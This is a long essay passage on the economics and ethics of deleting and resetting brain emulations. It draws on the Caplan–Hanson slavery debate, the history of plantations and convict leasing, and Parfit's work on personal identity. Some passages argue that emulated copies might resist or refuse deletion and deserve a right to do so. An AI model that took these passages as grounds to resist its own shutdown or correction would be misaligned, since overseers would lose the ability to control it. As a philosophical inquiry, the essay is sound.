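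But a small charge makes each reset more expensive, so the owner keeps each copy working for longer. On the straight-line fatigue curve, a one-hour charge lengthens Ruth's best run from 1.9 hours to 5.6, by which time she is working at 72 per cent of her fresh rate. The owner deletes fewer copies, but the copies spend more of their time tired. The owner will let her sleep only when a reset and the charge together cost more than a night's sleep. With eight hours of sleep and a six-minute reset, that takes a charge of 7.9 hours, or about $24. Just below that level, the owner would work each copy for nearly twelve hours, until her output had dropped to 42 per cent, and then delete her. A government that introduced a charge would therefore need to set it high or limit working hours as well.

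The closest existing proposal is in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, where Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that developers of the most advanced AI systems should permanently store the full state of each instance when they end it, so that somebody could revive it later and give it a better existence. They think it may be reasonable to spend around 0.1 per cent of the budget on this. They are writing about the AI systems of the time, not emulations, but the same duty could apply to Ruth's owner.

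For a two-hour run, 0.1 per cent is the cost of about seven seconds of running, which wouldn't persuade anybody to pay for an hour's rest. Storing Ruth in full would probably cost more. At today's prices for disks and brain simulation, keeping the final state of every two-hour run would add about 0.6 to 1.1 per cent, which is still only about a minute of running. Where full storage is too expensive, Bostrom and Shulman would accept storing enough information to work out the final state exactly. For Ruth, that would be her starting snapshot, a record of everything she saw and heard, and any random numbers the program used. A duty to store her might make her deletion less final, but it would not make her owner treat her any better beforehand.

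Another approach makes whoever creates a copy responsible for supporting her. One commenter in the *Superintelligence 18* thread proposes that people could copy themselves as often as they liked if they sustained every copy. In a longer version of the idea, each family of copies has its own income, runs its own affairs, and can end members it can no longer afford. Another commenter objects that if a family may kill its members without penalty, it can presumably abuse them too. A law against abuse would have to settle, for example, whether threatening a copy with deletion counts. The objection is strong, because support would protect a copy only for as long as the family wanted to keep her.

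Bostrom and Shulman also propose that designers ensure digital minds spend the overwhelming majority of their subjective time above the point where life goes from bad to good, and no time far below it. They say regulators should prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. They would avoid creating a mind who was likely to be miserable even if she would approve of her own creation, because her maker could have engineered that approval.

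These standards address a problem that a charge on deletion doesn't. An owner could let Ruth sleep every night and never delete her, but keep her anxious all day because anxious accountants make fewer mistakes. The owner would owe no deletion charge but would break a rule about how she feels.

The rule would be harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to look inside privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest digital inspectors who forget what they have seen, like Hanson's police spurs. The inspectors would still have to judge how Ruth felt. They could ask her, but an owner who tests thousands of snapshots can pick one who says she is fine. The rule would also need to cover competing owners, since considerate ones who bore the cost alone could be driven out of business. For the same reason, Bostrom and Shulman want the most ethically concerned AI developers not to burden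 themselves so heavily that they become uncompetitive.

### Who would still be looked after

Without such rules, an owner who wanted only profit would still look after two kinds of worker. One is an instance with knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a Ruth who has managed one family's affairs for ten years. Resetting her to her first day would cost far more than giving her a week's holiday. The other is the template, but only until her owner has the last planned snapshot.

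These workers might account for a very small share of all the hours that emulations live through. If a template spends 20,000 hours in training and care and is then copied for a million two-hour runs, the copies live through two million subjective hours, or 99 per cent of the total. The owner would spend no more than six minutes on each copy.

The copies benefit from the care that went into the template. If the worker was rested and content when her owner saved her, the copies start out that way, and many may still be content at the end of a short run. But a copy whose two hours go badly has little protection. If her output drops far enough, her owner will step in, usually by ending her. If she is miserable but works just as fast, her owner has no financial reason to do anything.

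## What slavery shows about replacement cost and care

Slave owners weighed the cost of caring for workers against the cost of replacing them. If cheap replacements remove the reason for care, owners should have treated enslaved workers worse when replacements were cheap, and historians have records that can help test this. In 2016, Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan debated what the history of slavery implies for emulations.

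### Caplan's prediction

In a 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan asked why the makers of emulations wouldn't motivate them with threats of exhaustion, pain and sudden death. Hanson notes in the book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain. Caplan replied that this is because free workers would quit, which slaves can't do. He also asked why owners wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, such as humble workaholics with little personal life.

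Caplan argued this more fully that July. He thinks most humans won't regard emulations as human, so the law won't protect them. Humans will at first decide whose brain to copy and what conditions each copy wakes up in, and slavery will be one of the options. He argues that the only selfish reason not to choose slavery is that an owner doesn't know how much a worker can do, and that copying solves this problem.

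A planter who sets a very high quota and whips everyone who misses it will mostly whip people who could never have met it, so he injures his own workforce for nothing. In a reply to Hanson, Caplan points out that an owner who threatened to execute everybody below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine workers in ten. Caplan thinks owners often added cash and better treatment to their threats because they didn't know how much each worker could do. Ruth's owner, though, could find out by starting a few dozen copies, threatening them with death, and recording how many tax returns they finish. The owner could then threaten to torture any later copy that finishes fewer.

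Caplan isn't troubled by this prospect because he doubts that emulations would be conscious, but his argument about incentives works just as well if they are. His example of terror producing difficult mental work is weak. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly, but they also had stolen American designs, and Stalin gave the successful ones cars and country houses.

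### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *The Future of Slavery*, an Overcoming Bias post that reviews the economics of slavery. Owners relied on close control and pain for work like rowing, mining and picking cotton. They more often let domestic slaves and craftsmen decide how to do their work and keep some of their earnings, and they rarely hurt them. Hanson attributes much of this difference to the complexity of the work, and expects most emulations to have complex jobs.

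In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on the same blog, he explains why complexity matters. If the boss of a galley can see every oarsman, he can whip whoever slacks. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish everyone or no one. If he learns only when the ship arrived, the weather affects the arrival time so much that rowing harder barely changes a man's chance of being whipped. A captain who chooses the route knows things about winds and pirates that the boss doesn't, so the captain must gain something from using that knowledge well. Resentful workers can also do damage that nobody traces to them.

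Caplan's tests would show what Ruth can do in general. Hanson replies that in a complex job, most of what a boss needs to know is about the particular situation. If a tax return took Ruth all morning, her boss would need to know whether she was slacking or the client had brought unsorted receipts.

Her owner could give a second copy of Ruth the same shoebox and compare the results, but both copies have the same grievances, so if one is slacking the other probably is too. Copies under threat of death might work harder, though they would also know that every later copy would have to match whatever they achieved. I think Hanson is right about complex work and Caplan is right about work whose results an owner can easily count. This is bad for Ruth, because short, well-defined tasks have the easiest results to count and are also the best suited to resets.

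Caplan and Hanson also disagree about docility. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because owners needn't spend money frightening them. Hanson says in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and found none suggesting that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. This evidence is a good reason to doubt that nearly all emulations would be docile slaves. It is less reassuring about any one job, since Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill a whole slave sector.

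### Whether low wages would discourage slavery

Before the book came out, Hanson gave another argument in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. He said that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that high wages were what tempted slavers. An owner gains only the difference between what a worker earns and what she costs. If an hour of Ruth's work sells for $3.03 and costs $3 to run, her owner makes three cents, which also has to cover watching and punishing her. One reader of Hanson's review calculates that if emulations earned 0.1 per cent above subsistence, monitoring that cost 0.1 per cent would use up the whole profit.

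The argument is sound if wages fall that far. On Hanson's looser estimate, Ruth might earn up to $12 an hour, which leaves an owner $9. The argument also assumes that a slave costs as much to run as a free worker. But a free Ruth who insisted on sleep and time off would have to earn enough to cover them, so an owner who reset her instead could profit at a wage that would barely support her if she were free. Free emulations who made spurs of themselves could match the owner's costs, but only by giving up the same rest.

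Even where the argument works, it only concerns whether anyone would bother to own Ruth, and it doesn't protect her once someone does. An owner who makes three cents an hour from her loses only three cents for each hour she isn't working.

### Bradley Hansen's corrections

In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), Bradley Hansen, an economic historian who says he has no idea what an "em" is, disputes several claims in Robin Hanson's review. Hanson wrote that slaves made up about 10 per cent of the population of the American South. Hansen points out that the figure was at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and as high as 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hanson also put the share of slave babies with white fathers at 1 to 2 per cent. About 10 per cent of former slaves interviewed by African Americans said their father was white, and Hansen concludes that nobody knows the true figure.

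He also objects that historians don't treat indentured servitude, in which people sold their labour for a fixed term, as equivalent to slavery. And he doubts Hanson's suggestion that badly working credit markets might explain why owners kept slaves instead of letting them buy their freedom on credit. Those markets were well developed and helped planters buy slaves.

The first correction matters most because Hanson uses the rarity of slavery as evidence against Caplan, yet South Carolina had a thriving export trade and enslaved most of its people. The point about credit also makes Hanson's alternative explanation more important, that close control was especially productive on plantations. This explanation supports Caplan, at least for simple work.

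### Caribbean planters before and after 1807

This section tests a theory held by British abolitionists. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2023), the founders of an 1823 anti-slavery society believed that once planters could no longer import people from Africa, they would improve conditions so that the slaves they already had would live longer.

Before the 1760s, planters generally found it cheaper to work slaves to death and import replacements than to look after them, according to Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy*. One in three new arrivals died within three years, so a planter had to buy three people to have two left. After Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, he could replace a worker only by buying one from another planter or waiting for a child to grow up.

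There is good evidence that treatment improved. People who are hungry or ill as children tend to grow up shorter, so adult height is a rough measure of childhood nutrition and health. *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery* (Ward, 2018) examines the recorded heights of runaway slaves and former slaves held in Jamaican workhouses between 1788 and 1838. Over the period, adults born in Jamaica became taller, and the gap between them and the shorter adults born in Africa widened. This evidence doesn't depend on the claims of planters, who said after 1807 that they were treating slaves better, or of abolitionists, who didn't believe them (Thierens, 2009, *History This Week No*).

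Slave deaths in Jamaica exceeded births by a growing margin between 1817 and 1832. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, attributes most of the gap to the ageing of the last people brought from Africa, rather than to worse treatment. By the late 1820s the Jamaican-born population was replacing itself, and babies and young children were surviving much more often. In the full article, Ward (2023) adds that most slaveholders took measures to encourage births.

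The ban can't explain all of this, because the improvement began earlier. Sheridan (1983) estimates that without imports Jamaica's slave population would have shrunk by 3.6 per cent a year in the first quarter of the eighteenth century, and by only 2.0 per cent in the last. Slave prices were already rising by then, which fits the theory, but living conditions on the island may have been improving for other reasons. After 1807, planters also faced a hostile campaign in Britain, compulsory registration of slaves and, from 1823, government pressure to treat them better. *Sir John Gladstone and the Debate over the Amelioration of Slavery* (2018) points out that these pressures gave planters reasons to make slavery look humane.

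One estate shows the opposite effect. Joseph Foster Barham II, owner of the Mesopotamia sugar estate in Jamaica, was appalled by the slave trade and stopped buying new arrivals from Africa in 1792. Brasenose College's *Research Sketch*, by Simon Smith and Martin Forster, reports that the risk of death was about 55 to 75 per cent higher for women who arrived after that year than for those who had arrived before. Without these new workers, the estate sent more women into the cane fields, the hardest work there. Smith and Forster estimate that continuous field work shortened survival by about 30 per cent. *Surviving Slavery*, a paper on the same estate, found no such increase in risk for men.

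Gosse, in *Abolition and Plantation Management in Jamaica, 1807-1838*, is more pessimistic than Ward about the island as a whole. He argues that the ban had disastrous effects on slaves' health and labour because many planters refused to change their management. Ward's height data cover far more than one estate, so I find his account more convincing for the average slave. But Mesopotamia shows that a higher replacement cost doesn't always help, because it gives an owner a reason to get more work out of existing workers as well as a reason to keep them alive.

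### Hired men in place of slaves

In the 1830s a company dug the New Basin Canal through the swamps of New Orleans, during outbreaks of yellow fever. According to Irish America (2024), slaves were thought too expensive to lose, so Irish immigrants did the digging. Employers on such projects often paid them a dollar a day.

A healthy young slave in New Orleans cost roughly a thousand dollars at the time. If his food and lodging cost 30 cents a day, an invented figure, a hired man would have cost $140 more than a slave over a season of 200 working days. Ignoring what the slave could have earned elsewhere, hiring would have been cheaper once the risk of death over the season exceeded 14 per cent, because the employer lost nothing when a hired man died.

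The death toll is very uncertain. IrishCentral gives a range of 8,000 to 30,000 but says no official records exist. The case is therefore better evidence of whom employers chose for dangerous work than of how many people it killed. The American travel writer Frederick Law Olmsted described the same choice on a smaller scale in 1856. As a riverboat in Alabama took on cotton, slaves rolled the bales down from the top of the bank while Irishmen stood at the bottom, where the bales landed. The mate told him the slaves were worth too much to risk.

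These examples allow a closer comparison than the Caribbean one, since the slaves and the Irishmen worked in the same place at the same time for the same employers. But the Irishmen, unlike the slaves, could leave, and some presumably took the risk because they were desperate for the wages. Being free protected them from the whip, but it also meant that no owner would lose a thousand dollars if one of them died.

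### Convict leasing

After the Civil War, Southern states rented prisoners to mines, railways and plantations. Employers paid a fee for the convicts but didn't own them, and if one died, they rented another (*Convict Leasing in the South*, Who Built America?). The title of Mancini's (1996) history of the practice, *One Dies, Get Another*, comes from a Southern delegate at a conference in 1883, who said that a man who owned a good slave could afford to look after him, but that nobody owned the convicts.

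In a review of the book, the economist Garland Brinkley (1999) reports that leased convicts in Alabama died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states without leasing, and that a quarter of all black leased convicts died in 1873. He concludes, as the delegate did, that when an owner can replace an asset at no cost, money spent on maintaining it only reduces profit.

But the comparison is with other prisoners, so it doesn't prove that leased men fared worse than slaves had. Many leased men also worked in coal mines, which were dangerous for everybody. Racism made the system worse and kept it supplied with workers. Muller reports that fifteen years after the war, Georgia imprisoned African Americans at more than 12 times the rate of whites. Some of the cruelty had nothing to do with profit. In Arkansas, where no official had the power to check on prisoners, guards made them fight each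 other for entertainment, sometimes to the death.

Replacing a convict eventually became more expensive for private employers, as competitive bidding pushed lease prices toward the wages of free workers. Mancini thinks this and years of economic decline did much more than moral opposition to end leasing. The convicts gained little, because states put them to work on public chain gangs, where Brinkley says life was still short and brutal. Unlike private employers, a state could still replace a convict by convicting someone else.

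Georgia and Alabama also show that replacement cost protects a worker only if the person directing the work has to pay it. Hanson similarly notes that distant slave owners often left their slaves under local managers who were rewarded for immediate output. Ruth would be in the same position if a firm rented her by the hour and somebody else paid for the reset.

### The low price of people today

The sociologist Kevin Bales argues in *Disposable People* (1999) that slaves have become so cheap that their holders no longer treat them as investments. In a 2010 talk he put the average price at about $90, against a historical average of about $40,000 in today's money. He attributes the fall mainly to rapid population growth, which left many poor people without protection. A holder who paid so little has no reason to pay a doctor, and Bales describes holders throwing people out once they are too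 ill to work.

The price of a slave has fallen enormously, but there have been other enormous changes too. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, so holders have to hide it and can't count on keeping anybody for long, which would discourage them from investing in a worker at any price. Most modern slavery is also debt bondage, in which the "price" is often a small loan, so comparing it with an auction price in 1850 probably exaggerates the fall.

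Bales' evidence counts against a simple version of Hanson's argument about wages, since many people live in slavery today in places where free workers earn very little. A slaveholder there can still profit by spending less on people than they need to stay healthy. Ruth's owner can't run her on half the electricity, so he would have to save money by cutting her rest.

### Where a reset differs from a new worker

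In all these cases, the replacement was a different person. A digger or cane cutter was easy to replace, but a new carpenter needed years of training, and buyers paid more for slaves with a craft. Hanson thinks owners treated craftsmen better because their work was complex, and Caplan thinks it was because owners didn't know how much craftsmen could do. A simpler explanation, compatible with both, is that when a carpenter died, his owner also lost his training. Ruth's training is saved in the snapshot, so her skill as an accountant protects her much less than a carpenter's skill protected him.

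An owner can also reset a worker after harm that would have killed or crippled a human. A planter who whipped a man too hard lost some of the man's work for weeks, which limited the whipping even if the planter felt no pity. Ruth's owner could terrify an instance until she broke down and have the same accountant back at her desk in six minutes. Threatening her with death might achieve little if she expects to be deleted that evening anyway, so an owner who wanted to frighten her would have more reason to use pain. But if somebody later freed Ruth, they could start her from a snapshot her owner had made before he mistreated her, which nobody could do for the convicts who died in Alabama.

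Slave owners also had to worry about revolts, which Hanson says were more common where owners worked slaves to death. Jamaica's revolt of 1831 damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates and helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery. Copies who run for two hours would struggle to organise such a revolt. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, predicts that emulations will resist deletion, but notes that copies with only enough computing time for their tasks would have little chance to work out how.

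Some of the worst harms in these cases wouldn't apply to emulations. Yellow fever killed canal diggers, and employers of convicts saved money on food, clothing and medicine. Ruth's owner would instead save money by cutting her sleep, her time with others and her time to recover from a bad morning.

The closest parallel to the template is probably the Jamaican children whose survival improved after 1807. Once planters could no longer buy adults, they spent more on the babies who would become their next workers, even though those children would do no useful work for years. Meanwhile, more women went into the cane fields at Mesopotamia. A planter had to be careful with these women because they were also the mothers of his future workers. Ruth's owner doesn't face that conflict, because his next worker comes from the snapshot.

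## Whether being reset is death or forgetting

A planter who worked a man to death killed him. It is less clear whether Ruth's owner kills anyone by resetting her at six in the evening, because six minutes later an accountant with her name, her childhood memories and her knowledge of tax law is back at the desk. Ruth may only have forgotten her day, or she may have died and been replaced by a very similar person. Asking her after the reset wouldn't help, because she would feel fine either way.

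The question arises only if emulations are conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks they would be. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he imagines tiny devices replacing a person's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly the job of the neuron it replaces. The person would behave just as before. If consciousness faded along the way, the person would lose much of their experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed, which Chalmers finds very implausible. Philosophers who think that consciousness needs living tissue disagree, and if they are right, a reset kills nobody. The rest of this section assumes that Chalmers is right.

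### Forgetting a night out

Hanson predicts that emulations will see a spur's end as choosing not to remember part of themselves. His prediction could come true even if this view is mistaken, because emulations who held it would be cheaper to hire.

Shulman, crediting a 1994 essay by Hanson, suggests that people who care mainly about psychological similarity might think deleting an emulation and replacing her with a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of carousing. The comparison is appealing because people do forget nights this way, and nobody treats it as a death. But it takes the point of view of the person who wakes up, and the new Ruth has nothing to complain about. Tired Ruth, who is about to be deleted, is in the position of the drinker during the night that will be forgotten.

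The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in a passage on amnesia, described something close to the position Ruth has been in since nine o'clock. He had taken sleeping pills that leave people awake for an hour but erase their memory of the second half. During that half-hour he remembered his past as usual, but nobody would ever remember what he was thinking and doing. He called it a psychological branch-line, which would end when he fell asleep.

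### What Parfit thinks matters in survival

Parfit held that what matters is how a future person's mind is related to yours, not whether that person will be you. As Shulman quotes him, this relation consists of psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of seventy may remember nothing about being five, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being twenty. Parfit thought that perhaps any cause of these links would be enough, in which case loading a file would be too.

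In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars out of new matter. In the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks to his replica by video, and the replica promises to love his wife, bring up his children and finish his book. Parfit claims that the dying man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

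The man on Earth and the replica have the same past, but the replica doesn't remember anything that happens to the man after the scan. According to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, Parfit used the sleeping pill example to answer this difficulty. If losing half an hour of memory is tolerable, the imperfect link to the replica may be too.

By this reasoning, a Ruth whose owner deletes her after one hour loses very little. She loses twice as much time as Parfit did with his pill, and nearly everything else about her is also true of the next instance. A Ruth who works for a day before being deleted still loses less time than the dying man spends on Earth. If she spent the day on tax returns, she may not have formed any plans that the next instance doesn't already have.

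A year adds little to Ruth's forty years of memories, but it may include most of what she is now doing and hoping for. In a dialogue in Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, a digital person called Alice says death scares her because nobody like her would be left, her plans would come to nothing, and people who care about her would lose her. A reset after an hour does hardly any of this, but a reset after a year may wreck Ruth's plans, and she won't recognise a friend she made that year. Connectedness is a matter of degree, so Parfit's account gives no run length at which forgetting becomes death.

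His account also depends on someone living on. The replica on Mars lives for another forty years and finishes the book. Hanson's spurs have a similar survivor, because the main Ruth wakes up the next day and continues her life. But if an owner retires the template and resets every instance to the same Monday morning, each Ruth's successor will be reset too, and nobody will finish the book. The forgetting view is therefore much more convincing for Hanson's spurs than for a workforce that always restarts from the same old snapshot.

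### The case for calling it death

Parfit (1987) admits in *A Response* that he struggled to believe his own conclusion. He says it is far easier to think that what matters is whether anybody alive will be him, and that this ordinary belief returns when he forgets the arguments.

On the ordinary belief, tired Ruth is a subject with her own experiences and plans. After the reset, nobody remembers what she has done since nine or carries out what she decided at lunch. Her replacement's life is not hers. Parfit's dying traveller notices that when he pinches himself, his replica feels nothing. Chalmers similarly says that if somebody killed him and spared a perfect twin, he would die, though the twin's survival might be some consolation.

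Some philosophers think that one person can branch into two, which sounds more comforting. As Parfit describes it, David Lewis proposed that when somebody divides, there were two people all along who shared their early stages, like two roads that run together before they fork. On this view, the Ruth who ends at six is as old as the template, rather than nine hours old, because she shared its whole life until that morning. But the two are separate after the fork, so one of them dies at six. Parfit asks in reply whether the shared stage is also continuous with the other person's future. It is, so on his account even the Ruth who will soon die has, in the morning, the connection to a future that matters, but by six the shared stage is over.

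Another view is that a person survives only if there is no branching. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes give this as Parfit's suggestion for what identity is, as distinct from what matters. On this view, if an owner starts two hundred instances from Monday's snapshot, none of them is the same person as Sunday's Ruth, but if the owner starts only one and the template isn't running, that instance is Ruth. It seems odd that her survival should depend on whether somebody runs another copy.

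### Starting the next Ruth early, or changing her slowly

Chalmers gives one argument that uploading a brain would kill its owner and another that the owner would survive. Both can be adapted to resets.

In the argument for death, the upload starts while the original is still alive. There are then two people, so the upload isn't the original, and destroying the original brain shouldn't change that. Similarly, suppose Ruth's owner starts the next instance on a spare machine at five o'clock and deletes the tired one at six. The two could talk on the phone during that hour, so they are plainly two people, and the one who ends at six seems to die. Now suppose the owner waits until five past six to start the next instance. Tired Ruth's last hour is the same, and it is hard to see how something that happens after her deletion could turn her death into forgetting.

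In the argument for survival, engineers replace 1 per cent of a brain each month. No single step seems to kill the person, so the person apparently survives all hundred. Replacing the brain faster shouldn't make a difference, and perhaps replacing it all at once shouldn't either. Ruth's owner could likewise undo the day's changes to her synapses while she sleeps, 1 per cent at a time. She would lose the memory of lunch, then of the man with the yacht, until her state matched the morning snapshot exactly. If a drug did this to a human, we would say it had caused amnesia. Yet the machine would hold the same numbers as after an ordinary reset. Real resets might resemble this, if owners overwrite only the data that has changed.

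A defender of the death view can reply that she survives because the steps are gradual. If sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, it remains the same ship, while a copy built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply to the argument for survival, and that the best reply to the argument for death is that the original survives as both people. The second reply works for someone who uploads, because the copy starts from his latest state. It works less well for tired Ruth, because she has been on one side of the split since it happened at nine in the morning. Chalmers leans towards thinking that uploading is survival, though he would hesitate before doing it. Someone could share his optimism about uploading and still think that a reset is death.

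Parfit would say that once Ruth knows which memories will be erased and who will run afterwards, there is nothing left to find out. Similarly, if a club stops meeting and some people later start one with the same name and rules, most of us don't think there is a deep fact about whether it is the same club. This view offers limited comfort, because Parfit also concludes that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated.

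### What philosophers say

In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked 931 philosophers whether a person who uses a teletransporter like Parfit's survives or dies. PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results* cover 1,785 philosophers and add a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Not everyone answered every question.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
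| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 25.5% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.8% |

The 2020 survey covered a much broader group than the earlier one, and its percentages leave out people who skipped the question, so its higher figure for death doesn't show that philosophers changed their minds.

The answers depend heavily on what people think a person is. According to Chalmers, 67 per cent of those who held a psychological view of identity in 2009 said that the traveller survives, compared with 12 per cent of those who held a biological view. Fewer philosophers think a person survives uploading than teletransportation, probably in part because some doubt that software can be conscious. Ruth is already software, so the teletransporter is the closer comparison for her.

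Neither survey asked about resets. The designers chose widely discussed topics, and few philosophers have written about resets. They also worded the questions briefly, as in "survival or death?", and so short a label couldn't say how long the instance had run or whether any others were still running. Shulman points out that the 2009 question covers only a person's descendants, not siblings copied from the same ancestor. Parfit's traveller arrives on Mars remembering that he pressed the button, while Ruth's replacement remembers nothing after nine o'clock, so fewer philosophers would probably call a reset survival, especially after a long run.

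### Three difficult resets

Suppose that one afternoon, while going through a widow's accounts, Ruth decides to ring the brother she hasn't spoken to for six years. Hanson's description no longer fits her, because she now has something she wants to remember. She could leave a note, but the next Ruth will read it without having had the afternoon that changed her mind, and may not ring. On the forgetting view, the note saves part of what Ruth would lose, while on the death view it is more like a will. Storing her final state would be better, because if somebody later runs it, she can ring her brother herself. Chalmers says that, for an optimist, rebuilding somebody from records is like waking them from a long coma.

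Suppose she asks her owner not to reset her. In Karnofsky's other sketch, someone with a deadline orders a temporary copy of themselves and then wakes up as the copy. The original argues, over a video call, that we could describe any night's sleep as one person ceasing to exist and another waking up with the same memories. The copy isn't persuaded, with good reason, because sleepers wake up remembering the day before. The original says that tomorrow's person will be missing only today's memories, but today is the only day the copy has had apart from the original.

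Even if Parfit is right, and Ruth's request is a mistake because she will only forget something, her owner isn't entitled to ignore it. A nurse who slipped one of Parfit's pills into the tea of a patient who had refused it would be doing something seriously wrong, even though nobody would die.

In the third case, the snapshot is ten years old, but its age alone does no harm. If nobody has run Ruth since the owner saved her, starting her again takes nothing from anyone. The harm depends on how much the instance who ends has lived through since the save. At a thousand times human speed, yesterday morning's snapshot could be almost three subjective years out of date. A Ruth who has spent ten subjective years making friends and changing her mind would lose so much that even Parfit's account makes a reset look close to death.

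Which of two owners treats workers worse can also depend on which view is right. One owner runs Ruth for ten subjective years and then resets her once, while another resets her every evening for the same ten years. On the forgetting view, the second owner may be kinder, because Ruth suffers 3,650 small losses instead of one terrible one. On the death view, the second owner ends 3,650 lives and the first ends only one. A charge on each deletion would encourage longer runs, so it makes sense on the death view but could do harm on the forgetting view.

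### Whether the morning's agreement binds the copy

Ruth agrees at half past eight that her owner may copy her at nine and delete the copy at six. The copy remembers agreeing. Whether the agreement binds the copy depends partly on whether the copy is the person who agreed.

Parfit imagines that he committed a crime before the scan and that the police catch his replica, called Backup. The judge says Backup's psychological connections to Parfit make him guilty. Backup protests that he never chose to resemble Parfit and can't deserve punishment for something Parfit did before Backup existed. Parfit expects most of us to side with Backup. Ruth's copy could make the same argument about the contract. Her owner could answer, following Lewis, that the copy and the template shared the morning, so the copy did sign it.

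An owner who relies on Parfit to show that deletion isn't death has a harder time holding Ruth to her contract. Parfit concludes that if people could deserve punishment only because of some deep fact about identity, nobody ever deserves it, because there is no such fact. The same reasoning could make old promises less binding. The owner would need to explain why identity mattered when Ruth signed the contract but not when she tried to get out of it.

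Even a copy who is bound by her promise may be entitled to change her mind. Volunteers in medical experiments can drop out, and courts usually make an employee who breaks a contract pay compensation instead of forcing her to work. If being reset is death, Ruth has agreed to be killed, and hardly any court would enforce that. If it is forgetting, her promise is like agreeing to take a pill that makes her forget, and she can still refuse it when the time comes.

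It also matters whether Ruth understood what she was agreeing to. The copy in Karnofsky's sketch had only half listened to the company's explanation, and complains, "I didn't want to BE the copy!" Karnofsky suggests that the company should ideally require a consultation first. If Ruth makes 200 copies and carries on herself, 201 people will remember agreeing, and 200 of them will end that evening. She should probably agree only if she would accept being one of the 200.

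### Choosing workers who say yes

An owner who wants workers willing to be reset can look for people who already think a reset is survival, rather than persuade anyone. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, more than a quarter of the philosophers who answered the question thought that uploading was survival. The owner needs only one good accountant who thinks the same about resets, because that accountant can be copied.

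If an owner chooses someone as the template for a million workers because that person thinks a reset is only forgetting, the workers' agreement with that view is not evidence for it. They count as one opinion, and the owner left out the people who think a reset is death. The workers' agreement to be reset still has value, just as firefighters' agreement to climb ladders does when a brigade hires only people who aren't afraid of heights.

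The training that Shulman expects to strengthen workers' willingness is more troubling. If an owner alters Ruth until she says yes, her answer mostly shows that the training worked. A fairer test would be whether she had already said yes before the training and had agreed to the training knowing its purpose.

Owners could learn much more from asking copies at six o'clock, after the day's work, than at half past eight, before it starts. They could run a hundred copies through a working day and count how many still wanted to end. But this works only if the copies believe that refusing will save them. If they expect to be deleted whatever they answer, they may say yes just to be polite.

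### What a right to refuse would add

Hanson expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide, and thinks those who can veto copies of themselves would feel more strongly that their existence is their own. A copy who already exists and wants to go on living needs a different right, the right to refuse deletion, and if she uses it, someone has to pay to keep her running.

In Karnofsky's sketch, the reluctant copy eventually gets three choices. She can finish the work and end, finish it and retire to a slower community, or stay at normal speed as something like the original's identical twin. If she stays, neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again, because they have shown that they aren't suited to it. The rule is sensible for the company, but it also pressures her to give in, since her refusal takes away one of the original's ways of earning a living.

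If one worker in a thousand refuses to end, the expense depends mostly on whether she keeps running at human speed or retires to a slower one. At $3 an hour, a thousand two-hour runs cost $6,000. Running her at human speed for a year costs about $26,000, compared with $26 for slow retirement. An owner could easily afford to offer slow retirement, but human speed would be affordable only if wages were high enough for her to support herself.

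In return, the right to refuse would make the agreement of copies who accept a reset more believable, because they could have refused. It would also give owners a reason to keep runs short and tolerable, since a copy is less likely to refuse after a pleasant hour than after a year of making friends.

The owner could still get around a refusal in a way no human employer can. If Ruth says no at six o'clock, the owner could load a snapshot from half past five, rephrase the question, and repeat this until she says yes. A right to refuse would therefore have to treat the first no as final and forbid the owner to erase the Ruth who said it.

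## Whether suffering counts once it has been erased

Even if a reset kills nobody, Ruth may have had a terrible afternoon before it. Ending her and making her suffer are separate harms, and an owner can do either without the other. For example, an owner could delete her painlessly after a happy morning, or keep her anxious for forty years and never delete her.

Two workforces can also suffer equally but have very different numbers of endings. A million subjective hours could be one instance running for about 114 years or 500,000 instances running for two hours each. If the hours feel the same, the total suffering is the same, but the first workforce has one ending and the second has 500,000. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it cuts short, rapid turnover does more of this harm per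 year lived. They add that minds who die very young when they could have lived for a long time may have a strong claim to longer lives or other compensation. Such a claim would hold even if all their hours were pleasant.

### Parfit's two patients

Parfit imagines that he is in hospital for an operation that is safe but extremely painful. He has to cooperate with the surgeon, so he can't have an anaesthetic, and afterwards a drug will erase his memory of the last few hours. He wakes up not knowing whether the operation has happened. A nurse tells him that he either had ten hours of surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today. Parfit would much rather have had the ten hours, although that means ten times as much pain, and he thinks most people would agree.

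A newly started Ruth is like the first patient. If somebody tells her that yesterday's instance was in agony all afternoon, she may not be upset. Parfit says he would react this way even to a whole month of agony. He would regret the wasted month and might worry that the memories would come back, but the pain itself wouldn't distress him at all.

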